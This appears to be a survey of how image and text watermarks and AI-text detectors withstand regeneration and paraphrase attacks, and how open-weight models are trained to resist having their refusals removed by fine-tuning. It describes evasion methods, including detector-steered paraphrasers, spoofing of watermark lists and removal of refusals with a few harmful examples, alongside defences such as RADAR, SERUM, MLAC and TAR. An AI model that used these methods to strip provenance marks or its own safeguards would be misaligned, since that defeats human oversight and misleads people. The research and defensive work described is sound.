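Training the decoder on small rotations barely helped. At 5°, within the training range, the error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.8%. The analysis recommends a separate step that detects how the image has moved and realigns it before decoding. Watermarks with such a step, including DWSF and MaskWM, were among the few in WARP that handled rotation well. Training the whole system with a noise layer can achieve something similar. One version of Stable Signature, whose decoder was trained with rotations, kept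 a 95% detection rate under random rotations of up to 90°.

Some attacks work without shifting the image or using a generative model. In WARP, applying the same watermarking program a second time usually erased the first mark. Marks that depend on a secret key could survive if the second mark used a different key, but most neural marks have no key. Another published attack averages several marked pictures to isolate the pattern they share, then subtracts it.

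Picture size also affects how well a watermark seems to perform. Most decoders shrink a picture to a few hundred pixels across before reading it, which averages out fine distortions. After medium-quality JPEG compression, the average error rate in WARP was 20% for pictures 299 pixels square and 7% for pictures about 2,000 pixels wide. Attacks that redraw the picture weakened much less than compression did on large pictures.

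### Redrawing the picture

A regeneration attack passes a marked picture through a generative model that produces a near copy. The model is usually a diffusion model, which makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The attacker adds enough noise to obscure the faint mark but not the main shapes, then has the model remove the noise. The model fills in the lost detail from what it learned about pictures in general, so the new detail doesn't contain the mark. Adding more noise erases more of the mark but also changes the picture more.

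Other versions compress the picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it, or add and remove noise several times. A more drastic version starts from pure noise and uses the watermarked picture only as a guide to content and layout.

Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proved in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that a regeneration attack can remove a class of watermarks. According to *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), the proof applies to marks added to individual finished pictures by changes of limited size. This covers most noise-layer systems, because their penalty on visible change is meant to keep the mark small. An and colleagues say that the regeneration attack they trained against had removed nearly every mark in its designers' own experiments.

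In WARP, regeneration with FLUX, a recent image generator, was among the most destructive attacks. It removed most watermarks that had survived ordinary edits, and the redrawn pictures scored at or near the top of all attacked pictures on automatic measures of quality. However, a measure that compares each picture with the original showed a substantial change. The attack therefore suits someone who needs a good picture better than someone who needs that exact picture.

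### Marks that begin in the starting noise

A generator's owner can also put the mark in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. That noise influences shapes and layout as well as fine detail, so a near copy of the picture tends to keep traces of it. In WARP, two such marks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived regeneration much better than marks added after the picture was made. Marks in the starting noise work only for pictures the owner's model generates, so they can't protect an existing photograph.

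Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, use a simple form of this idea. They draw one noise pattern A, keep it fixed, and mix it with the fresh noise η for every picture:

η′ = √(1 − α) · η + √α · A

With α at 0.5, the fixed pattern and the fresh noise contribute equally to the starting noise. A small network learns to recognise images generated from this mixture. Detecting earlier watermarks of this type required running the diffusion process backwards to recover the starting noise, which took about two hours for 5,000 images. SERUM's detector checks the same number in two and a half minutes.

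The standard SERUM detector trains on distorted pictures, with more examples of the distortions it gets wrong. Kociszewski and colleagues also trained a version without distortions, to separate the effect of the starting noise from the effect of training on distortions. The table gives the share of marked pictures detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a score of about 1% means the detector no longer finds the mark. The two regeneration columns use the last 12 or 30 of 50 denoising steps, and the last column gives results for the final frame of a short video generated from the picture.

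| Mark | Rotation | Crop | JPEG | Regeneration, 12 steps | Regeneration, 30 steps | Video frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 94.6% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| RingID (starting noise) | 99.9% | 5.5% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 32.6% | 40.2% |
| SERUM, trained without distortions | 14.9% | 59.8% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 52.3% | 47.1% |
| SERUM, standard | 99.3% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 58.2% |

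Stable Signature did well on the edits its designers anticipated but failed completely under regeneration. The generator embeds the watermark as it creates the image, but the mark is still in the pixels. By contrast, the SERUM detector trained without distortions did much better under regeneration than under a simple rotation.

Training on ordinary distortions raised SERUM's detection rate under the stronger regeneration attack from 52.3% to 88.5%, although the training set contained no regenerated images. Rotation, however, had to be included in training. When Kociszewski and colleagues left out only rotation, the detection rate on rotated images was 18.5%, hardly better than after training with no distortions. When they left out only cropping, the rate on cropped images was 56.3%, slightly worse than with no distortions. When they left out only Gaussian noise, the rate on noisy images was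 still 91.7%, compared with 66.9% with no distortions.

These rates are somewhat favourable because, for ordinary edits, the researchers set a separate detection threshold for each kind of edit, whereas in actual use the edit is unknown. SERUM also changes the mix of pictures the model produces. FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ as a group from real ones, rose from 17.9 to 19.0 on average (lower is better).

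Attacks that take very little computation can also defeat starting-noise marks. According to Abud and colleagues, the winning entry in the 2024 NeurIPS watermark-removal challenge found that shifting a picture by several pixels can remove marks such as TreeRing, which hides a ring-shaped pattern in the starting noise. RingID, a relative of TreeRing, survived mild regeneration almost perfectly in the table above but failed when the picture was cropped to 75% and enlarged.

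### The argument that no mark can survive everything

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if two premises hold, an attacker with realistic computing power can remove any watermark without clearly lowering the quality of the output. The result applies even when the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which watermarking method the generator uses.

One premise is that there is a quality judge, which scores how well an output answers a prompt. The other is that there is a random editor, which makes small changes to an output. Each edit must have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality at least as high as before, and many edits in a row must be able to reach the whole range of good outputs.

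The attack alternates between an editor and a judge. Starting from the marked output, the attacker uses the editor to make a small change and keeps it only if the judge scores the result at least as high as the original. After enough rounds, the output is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt and no longer depends on where it started. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than to flag an unmarked output, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked outputs will flag about 1% of these.

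A defender can't get around this argument by making the detector flag most good images, because it would then flag other people's work too. The argument also applies however the defender trained the mark, so adding more distortions to the noise layer doesn't help.

Zhang and colleagues defend the judge by arguing that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. A model good enough to make the output should be able to grade it, so in principle the attacker can use the watermarked model itself as the judge. But a real judge makes mistakes, and a long series of edits may accumulate faults that it misses. To test for this with text, they had a stronger model, which took no part in the attack, compare the results with the originals. It preferred the originals only slightly.

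A larger difficulty is what counts as quality. The proof allows the attacker to end up with a different answer to the same prompt, such as another essay that would get the same grade. That is enough for a student who needs any good essay, or a propagandist who needs any convincing picture of a flood, but not for someone who wants to strip the mark from a specific artwork and sell it. For that person, the judge would also have to score resemblance to the original. The edits would then have to stay close to the original, and every picture that close might still carry the mark.

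The editor is easier to build than the judge, since it only has to replace a few words or redraw a small area, and a model much weaker than the generator can do that. It is harder to ensure that small edits can reach the whole range of good outputs. Changing one line of a working computer program may break it, so there may be no way to turn one good program into another through small edits that each leave a working program. Zhang and colleagues reply that a prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for a watermark, and that watermarks usually rely on good outputs being connected. This settles the case of a single good answer but leaves open prompts with many good answers in separate clusters, where a watermark could fit but small edits couldn't cross from one cluster to another.

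Even if the good outputs are connected, it may take many edits to get from one to another. The proof needs an upper limit on that number, and an attacker who can't query the detector has no direct way to know when to stop. Marks in the starting noise may be especially slow to remove this way, because many small edits would have to add up to a different layout.

In practice, the attack removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with a minor loss of quality, so both premises held well enough in those cases. Stable Signature is a weak test of the general claim for images because plain regeneration also removes it.

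Zhang and colleagues expect both premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has a thousand good answers. The attacker adds a condition unrelated to quality that only about one answer in a thousand meets, such as a limit on a number computed from the output. A model that can follow the instruction has about one acceptable answer left, so it can't choose a marked answer over an unmarked one. The models of November 2023 couldn't do the necessary calculation.

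## Can detectors and watermarks for AI-written text withstand paraphrase?

Someone who wants to pass off AI writing as their own can ask a second language model to reword it without changing its meaning, much as a regeneration attack redraws a picture. A designer can specify a range of rotation angles or compression strengths, but can't list every way to reword an essay, so any paraphrases used in training are a small sample of what an adversary could produce.

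Paraphrasing is a problem for both detectors and watermarks. A detector examines finished text for signs that a machine wrote it. A text watermark is a hidden pattern that a language model adds as it writes, so it works only if whoever runs the model cooperates.

### How detectors score a text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and drawing one. Because it usually draws likely tokens, its text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Statistical detectors measure this predictability and need no training of their own. The simplest ones run the text through a language model and average the log-probabilities of its tokens. DetectGPT replaces a few words and measures how far the probability drops, because a model's own text tends to be more probable than slight variations of it. Fast-DetectGPT does a similar calculation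 in one pass, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models.

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled examples of human and AI text. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2 output, is a common test case.

Detectors and watermark tests both give each text a score, and researchers often summarise the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But a school that punishes cheating has to pick one threshold and keep false accusations rare. For that purpose, a more relevant measure is TPR at 1% FPR, the share of AI texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

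Even a small paraphraser can defeat a statistical detector. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues reworded GPT-2 text one sentence at a time, which cut DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. Paraphrasing weakened OpenAI's trained detector less. Its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 100% to about 92%, and to 80% when the attacker could submit ten paraphrases of each text and keep the one with the lowest score.

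### RADAR's two losses

RADAR, the 2023 system that trains a detector and a paraphraser against each other, was an early attempt to put paraphrase into training. Hu and colleagues began with 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue the opening of each, which gave them matching human and AI texts. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. The paraphraser rewords a batch of AI texts.
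2. The detector estimates the probability that a human wrote each result.
3. The paraphraser changes its parameters to raise those estimates.
4. The detector changes its parameters to separate human text from both the original and the reworded AI text.

The loop stops when the detector no longer improves on a separate set of documents.

Write D(x) for the detector's estimate that a human wrote x, and G(a) for the paraphraser's version of an AI text a. With h as a human text, the detector minimises

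L_D = −E[ log D(h) ] − λ · E[ log(1 − D(a)) ] − λ · E[ log(1 − D(G(a))) ]

The first term penalises labelling human text as AI-written, and the other two penalise missing AI text before and after paraphrase. Because each AI text appears twice, once in its original form and once paraphrased, Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to balance the human and AI terms.

The paraphraser earns the reward D(G(a)). No gradient can pass back through a choice between words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely. Its loss is

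L_G = −E[ min(r, 1 + ε) · A ] − c · S

A is the reward relative to the average of recent rewards, and r is how many times more likely the paraphrase has become since the last round of updates. The cap 1 + ε stops one lucky paraphrase from changing the model too much. S measures the variety of the output, and c is a small weight. The reward has no term for preserving meaning, so nothing in the loss directly stops the paraphraser from changing what the text means. Even so, GPT-3.5 rated the trained paraphraser's output as better than that of the model it started from.

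The table gives AUROC averaged over eight language models and four collections of text. The last column gives results for GPT-3.5, a paraphraser that was not used in training.

| Detector | No paraphrase | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank (statistical) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT (statistical) | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| Entropy (statistical) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
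| OpenAI's trained detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

Log-rank and DetectGPT fell far below 0.5, so they usually rated paraphrased AI text as more human than human writing. RADAR scored about 32% higher than the best alternative against GPT-3.5, but slightly lower on text that had not been paraphrased. It also withstood repeated paraphrasing and DIPPER, a large model built for paraphrasing. RADAR did worse than its average on some kinds of text. Against GPT-3.5, it scored 0.955 on news articles but 0.763 on essays by non-native English speakers.

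Hu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to make the wording sound more human but gave it no feedback from any detector. The test therefore used an unfamiliar paraphraser but not an adaptive attacker.

### Paraphrasers that learn from detectors

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) used a detector to guide an ordinary language model toward the words that scored as most human while it paraphrased a text. They tested the method against four trained detectors, including RADAR, two statistical detectors and two watermarks. When OpenAI's detector guided the paraphrasing, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by an average of 87.9% across the eight.

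| Change in TPR at 1% FPR | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrase | Up 8.6% | Up 15.0% |
| Paraphrase steered by OpenAI's detector | Down 64.5% | Down 99.0% |

RADAR worked as intended against ordinary paraphrase. It also lost less than the average detector under the steered attack, so its training may have given it some lasting protection. But the attacker removed most of RADAR's detections without access to it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn to model human writing in roughly the same way, so text that one classifies as human tends to pass the others. If they are right, an accurate detector that anyone can download is also a good tool for evading other detectors.

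*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a paraphraser to evade detectors. The design resembles the attacker's half of RADAR's loop, except that the detectors stayed fixed and the paraphraser also received a small reward for keeping the meaning. Training used OpenAI's detector and Fast-DetectGPT, but not Binoculars or MAGE, a trained detector. In the test, the paraphraser reworded each of 14,656 AI texts once, without consulting any detector.

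With thresholds set to flag 1% of human texts, the four detectors caught an average of 2.4% of the reworded AI texts. The rate was 0.2% for Binoculars and for both detectors used in training, and 8.9% for MAGE. Three of the four therefore flagged reworded AI text less often than human writing. Mean AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Allowing a 5% false positive rate raised the mean detection rate only to 7.6%.

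RADAR was not among the four, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training would have helped. Ranganath and Ramesh say only that the rewrites kept "nontrivial semantic overlap" with the originals, so some of the rewrites that evaded detection may also have changed the meaning. They doubt that adversarial training can keep up, because there are so many ways to paraphrase and a detector trained against one may fail against another.

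### Training on one paraphraser's output

A simpler defence is to add paraphrases to the training data once, instead of training two models against each other. Zhao, Fu and colleagues did this with DIPPER in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (November 2026). Their detector sorts text into four classes: human writing, human writing that a model polished, human writing that a model reorganised, and text that a model wrote from a short opening. They tested it on versions of BBC news articles, with GPT-5.1 as a held-out paraphraser.

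| Test set | GPT-4o text, trained without paraphrases | GPT-4o text, trained with DIPPER | Claude text, trained without paraphrases | Claude text, trained with DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 98% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| DIPPER paraphrases included | 77% | 95% | 68% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 paraphrases included | 62% | 87% | 49% | 81% |

The figures show the share of texts classified correctly. Training on DIPPER's paraphrases clearly helped against GPT-5.1, a different and much more capable model. Adding texts that DIPPER had paraphrased twice did not consistently improve the results further. Zhao and colleagues chose not to train a paraphraser against their detector because that takes a lot of computation, so the results don't cover attacks like StealthRL.

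Their labeling is also debatable, because an article that a model had only polished keeps the label "low AI involvement" even after DIPPER has reworded all of it. They paraphrased the three classes with AI involvement but not the purely human texts, so the detector could have gained accuracy by learning that traces of a paraphraser rule out a human author.

### What happens when human text is paraphrased too

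People use language models to correct and reword their own writing, so a detector that reacts to traces of a paraphraser may flag that writing as AI-generated. Shill and Nandi measured this risk in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026) by applying each attack to both human and AI text. The table shows results for four of their nine detectors, with DIPPER as the paraphraser. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human documents.

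| Measure | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, nothing paraphrased | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, only AI text paraphrased | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, both paraphrased | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| AI text caught, unaltered | 74% | 69% | 24% | 21% |
| AI text caught, paraphrased | 68% | 59% | 21% | 6% |
| Paraphrased human text flagged | 14% | 20% | 3% | 0% |

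Paraphrasing only the AI text with DIPPER raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught a smaller share of it. This can happen because DIPPER leaves its own signature and makes the scores of AI texts more alike. AI texts that used to score very low now score above most human writing, which raises AUROC, but fewer AI texts reach the strict threshold for being flagged. When human text is also paraphrased with DIPPER, it picks up much the same signature and the apparent improvement disappears.

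RADAR was fairly stable under DIPPER, but it caught only 24% of unaltered AI text, despite having the highest AUROC in the table. When Shill and Nandi shortened the documents to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of the human-written ones. The choice of generator mattered more than paraphrase for most detectors. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human writing perfectly but scored 0.43 on text from one setting of an older model, MPT.

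Some simple attacks reduced detection more than DIPPER did. Inserting invisible characters lowered RADAR's detection rate to zero, but a program can delete those characters before scoring, which restores the original result. Synonym substitution can't be undone that way. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, probably because AI text consists largely of highly probable words and most synonyms are less probable.

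Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrase as a defence, but it made detection worse. They paraphrased every document before scoring it, much as some image classifiers randomly transform their input. This might have helped because an attacker can tune a document to get past a detector but can't control how a paraphraser will then reword it. In a test with 100 human and 100 AI documents and five paraphrases of each, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on clean text was 0.95 without this step and 0.81 with it. When an attacker had already paraphrased the text, the step lowered AUROC from 0.96 to 0.77. The average gap between AI and human scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18 because the paraphraser had replaced most of the wording that distinguished AI text from human text.

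### A ceiling on every detector

Better training might fix some of these failures, but Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit that applies to every detector. Let m(x) be the probability that the AI source produces text x, and h(x) the probability that the human source does. Total variation, or TV, measures how far apart the two are:

TV = ½ · Σ |m(x) − h(x)|,  summed over all possible texts

TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. It also equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags form such a set, so

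TPR ≤ FPR + TV

Plot the highest possible TPR against FPR. The line starts at TV, rises until it reaches 1 at FPR = 1 − TV, and stays there. AUROC is the area under this curve. The sloping part has width 1 − TV and average height (1 + TV)/2, and the flat part adds an area of TV. Together they give

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
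| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is the more discouraging one for a school. TV must be at least 0.89 for a detector to catch 90% of AI texts while accusing 1% of human writers. *Who Wrote This?*, a 2026 account of the same mathematics, gives the limit as an error rate. If half the texts come from each source, even the best detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time, or 40% when TV is 0.2.

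The formula doesn't give the value of TV for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and that an attacker can shrink it further by training a model to write like a particular person or group. They estimated that larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text, but they acknowledge that TV is extremely hard to measure from a limited sample. A successful paraphrase attack doesn't prove that TV is small either, because StealthRL's rewrites might still differ from human writing in ways that those four detectors don't measure.

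Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human ones, and the posts don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2, and a detector judging a single post is right 60% of the time. But among 100 independent posts from one account, about 60 will have the feature if an AI wrote them and about 40 if a person did, with a standard deviation of about 5 in both cases. Checking whether the count exceeds 50 gives the right answer about 98% of the time.

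If the total variation distance (TV) between two sources is above zero for a single text, the TV between collections of n independent texts from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of texts needed to bring it close to 1 grows as 1/TV², where TV is the single-text distance, so halving that distance quadruples the number of texts.

Both results are correct, but they suit different situations. Someone investigating a social media account may have hundreds of posts, while a teacher may have one essay. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent text, such as the sentences of one document, but *Who Wrote This?* notes that a longer text isn't guaranteed to reduce the error to zero. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the main argument also assumes the detector knows both distributions. But nobody knows exactly how a given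 student writes, and an attacker can switch to another paraphraser.

### Watermarks that add up over many words

A watermark lets the developer create a difference between human and AI text instead of relying on an existing one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design. The previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The model then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly before it draws the next one. As a result, it tends to pick a green token when several words would fit, but the boost makes almost no difference when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

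A detector that knows the rule can rebuild the list at every position and count the green tokens, without access to the language model. Someone who writes n tokens without knowing the lists will hit about γn green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √(nγ(1−γ)). If the text has g green tokens, then

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

gives the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds chance. Requiring z above 4 keeps false alarms to about 3 in 100,000. Here are some examples with γ = 0.5, counting each word as one token:

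| Words | Green words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 (70%) | 100 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 110 (55%) | 100 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 (55%) | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 1,020 (51%) | 1,000 | 0.9 |

If a paraphrase reduces the green share from 70% to 55%, the watermark becomes undetectable in a 200-word answer but remains detectable in a 2,000-word essay. This is because the excess of green words grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with its square root. Nobody trained this watermark on paraphrases. Its robustness comes from combining many weak clues, as in the reply by Chakraborty and colleagues, and as there, halving the excess quadruples the length needed. At 55% green, z reaches 4 after 1,600 words, while at 51% it takes 40,000 words.

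How much of a watermark survives paraphrase depends on how thoroughly the attacker rewords the text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER paraphrase watermarked passages. AUROC stayed above 0.85 for passages of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for passages that had about 600 tokens before the attack. They also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand, with prizes for the best. The students removed the watermark more effectively than the models did, but it was still detectable after about 800 tokens on average, even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to reuse names, long words and short phrases from the original, and each reused fragment preserves some of the watermark's pattern.

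Sadasivan and colleagues were more successful because they repeated the paraphrase. On passages of about 300 tokens, one round with DIPPER cut the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one round with a Llama 2 chat model cut it to 54.6%. With repeated rounds, detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7% in one test. Human raters judged that about 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases preserved the content well and 89% were well written. Detection fell to 4.0% when the attacker could also query the detector and keep the best of five rounds. The researchers left open how well the attack works on longer texts, where the watermark should be stronger.

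These results are compatible because one study measured how much text a detector needs after a single paraphrase, while the other kept the length fixed and paraphrased repeatedly. The reliability study also compared the watermark with RADAR. RADAR did well when GPT-3.5 paraphrased everything, but the watermark did better when someone pasted watermarked passages into a longer human-written document. A watermark detector can search for the stretch with the highest z-score, whereas the surrounding human text dilutes RADAR's evidence.

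The length of the seed involves another trade-off. If the previous five tokens determine each green list, changing one token changes the lists for the next five positions, so paraphrase does more damage to the watermark. If only one token determines it, an outsider can learn the lists by collecting enough marked text and counting which words follow which. Sadasivan and colleagues did this for 181 common words, using a million queries, and could then write text that the detector misclassified as the model's.

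### Edits with a proved limit

Some later designs come with a guarantee about edits. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) uses one fixed green list for the whole text, so changing a word doesn't affect how the detector judges its neighbours. The paper proves that η insertions, deletions or substitutions in a text of n tokens can lower z by at most

max{ (1 + γ/2)·η/√n,  (1 − γ/2)·η/√(n − η) }

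With γ = 0.5, a hundred edits to a thousand-token text can lower z by no more than about 4, whichever edits the attacker chooses. According to the paper, this makes the watermark twice as robust as the original green list. However, a fixed list should be easier to learn by counting words.

Green lists change how often the model uses each word. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) avoids this by tying the model's random draws to a secret sequence. The detector checks how well a text lines up with that sequence, allowing for words that someone has inserted or deleted.

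Cryptographers set a stricter requirement that no practical test can distinguish marked from unmarked text without the secret key. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) achieves this by drawing the model's randomness from a code that looks random to outsiders but lets the key holder correct errors. The watermark survives cropping and a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions, but a real opponent doesn't edit at random. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) extends the guarantee to a constant fraction of edits chosen by an adversary, including insertions, though its proof requires the model's vocabulary to grow with the level of security.

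Watermarked text follows such a code only loosely, because the model often has little choice about the next word. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) explains that the text may differ from the code at almost half of all positions before any edits. The code therefore has to tolerate changes to nearly half its symbols for the text to tolerate even a few edits. The "constant fraction" in these theorems can be very small, and a thorough paraphrase changes far more words than that.

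### Marks in the meaning of sentences

Semantic watermarks are tied to a text's meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. *SemStamp* (2023) represents the meaning of each sentence as a point in space, divides the space into regions, and marks some of them using a hash. The language model generates candidate sentences until one falls in a marked region. A faithful paraphrase should stay near the original point and usually in the same region. The paper tests this with a new paraphrase attack that avoids reusing pairs of neighbouring words. The attack works against token-based watermarks but only slightly weakens SemStamp.

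SemaMark, described in *A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Model against Paraphrasing* (2023), keeps the green list but seeds it with the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact words. A small shift in meaning can still change the seed if it crosses a boundary, so the system is trained to produce stable values and the detector allows for values near a boundary. The method depends on the language model's internal representations, so it doesn't work for models that outsiders can only query.

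These designs again depend on predicting how an attacker will paraphrase. SemStamp assumes that the attacker rewords one sentence at a time, but a paraphraser that takes a whole paragraph can merge, split and reorder sentences. *PMark* (2025), which describes another semantic watermark, reports that most existing marks are "nearly powerless" against paragraph-level paraphrase. To address this, its watermark links each sentence's mark to the meaning of several earlier sentences.

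A semantic watermark helps only if the attacker has to preserve the text's meaning, and the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' impossibility argument does not have to.

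## How are released model weights trained to resist fine-tuning?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change the safeguard itself, because it is stored in the weights, whereas paraphrasing changes only the text that a detector reads. Companies that serve a model over the internet often add separate filters for prompts and answers, but anyone running the model on their own computer can switch those off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, such as refusing harmful requests.

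Fine-tuning on only ten harmful requests with compliant answers can be enough to remove a model's refusals, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, benign datasets can also erode a model's safety training by accident.

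*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers one explanation, which it calls elasticity. Researchers saved copies of a model at successive points of fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies toward later ones and later copies back toward earlier ones. Training back toward earlier copies was easier, with a lower training loss for every model and dataset they tried. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the theory that a model's original training text influences its behaviour much more than the safety training data does because there is far more of it.

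A developer can't fix copies of a model that others have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update, but it could not have withdrawn downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One person who removes a safeguard can also share the modified model with everyone else. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a defender can only make removing it harder.

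### A training run as the transformation

If θ stands for the model's weights, an attack that fine-tunes them for K steps is a transformation t that repeats

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L_attack(θₖ)

The attacker's loss, L_attack, is low when the model gives the answers the attacker wants, and η is the step size. The weights after K steps are t(θ). The transformation family T covers the attacker's choices, such as the data, step size and number of steps.

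Fine-tuning differs from rotating a picture in two ways. A 10° rotation does the same thing to every picture, but each fine-tuning step depends on the current weights, because it follows the slope of the attacker's loss at that point. The attack therefore adapts to the safeguard even if the attacker knows nothing about it. Fine-tuning also takes far more computation to simulate, since each draw from T is a training run on a model that may have billions of weights.

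Some methods simulate a fine-tuning attack and penalise bad results at the weights the attack produces. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which surveys fifteen defences, calls these "look-ahead" methods. Other approaches don't simulate an attack. SEAM, for example, trains a model so that learning harmful answers damages its general abilities, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters hazardous text out of the original training data.

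### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced a look-ahead method in *Self-Destructing Models*. Their goal, task blocking, is to make a model so hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task that an attacker would do as well starting from scratch, while keeping the model useful for other tasks. For an attacker with n training examples, they measure the model's remaining advantage as

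advantage(n) = best accuracy starting from the released model − best accuracy starting from random weights

In both cases the attacker may search for the best fine-tuning settings. Blocking succeeds if the advantage is zero or less.

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop plays the attacker and trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop plays the defender and changes the original weights so that the next attack goes worse:

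θ ← θ − η ∇[ ℓ_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σ ℓ_harmful(θₖ) ]

Here ℓ_desired is the loss on a task the model should keep doing well, and the sum is over the attacker's losses after each inner step. Because of the minus sign, the update raises the attacker's average loss. The outer loop also improves the attacker's step size and the final layer that produces its answers, so the defender always trains against a competent attacker.

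Raising the attacker's loss can fail as a defense when a question has only two answers. A model that is always wrong has the highest possible loss, but an attacker can reverse its answers to get the right ones. MLAC therefore refits the attacker's final outputs before computing the loss, so that a reversed answer counts as correct.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". Otherwise, even a randomly initialised model could learn to identify gender with more than 90% accuracy from ten examples, so the pretrained model would have almost no advantage for MLAC to remove.

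The attacker then ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different settings and kept the best. Henderson and colleagues repeated this search six times. At every dataset size, fine-tuning the blocked model to identify gender worked about as poorly as starting from random weights, but the model still identified professions well. A simpler method that removed gender information without simulating any fine-tuning had no apparent effect on the attacker. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

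These results cover one pair of tasks and one tiny model. The defender also had to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. Henderson and colleagues measured only how well an attacker does with limited data, and left open how much more computation an attacker with plenty of data would need to overcome blocking.

### TAR's objective and training loop

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a 2024 method by Tamirisa and colleagues, applies the same two loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. In the main experiments, TAR is meant to stop the model from answering expert questions about biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity. The questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge that doesn't ask for dangerous details. Random guessing would score about 25% on this test.

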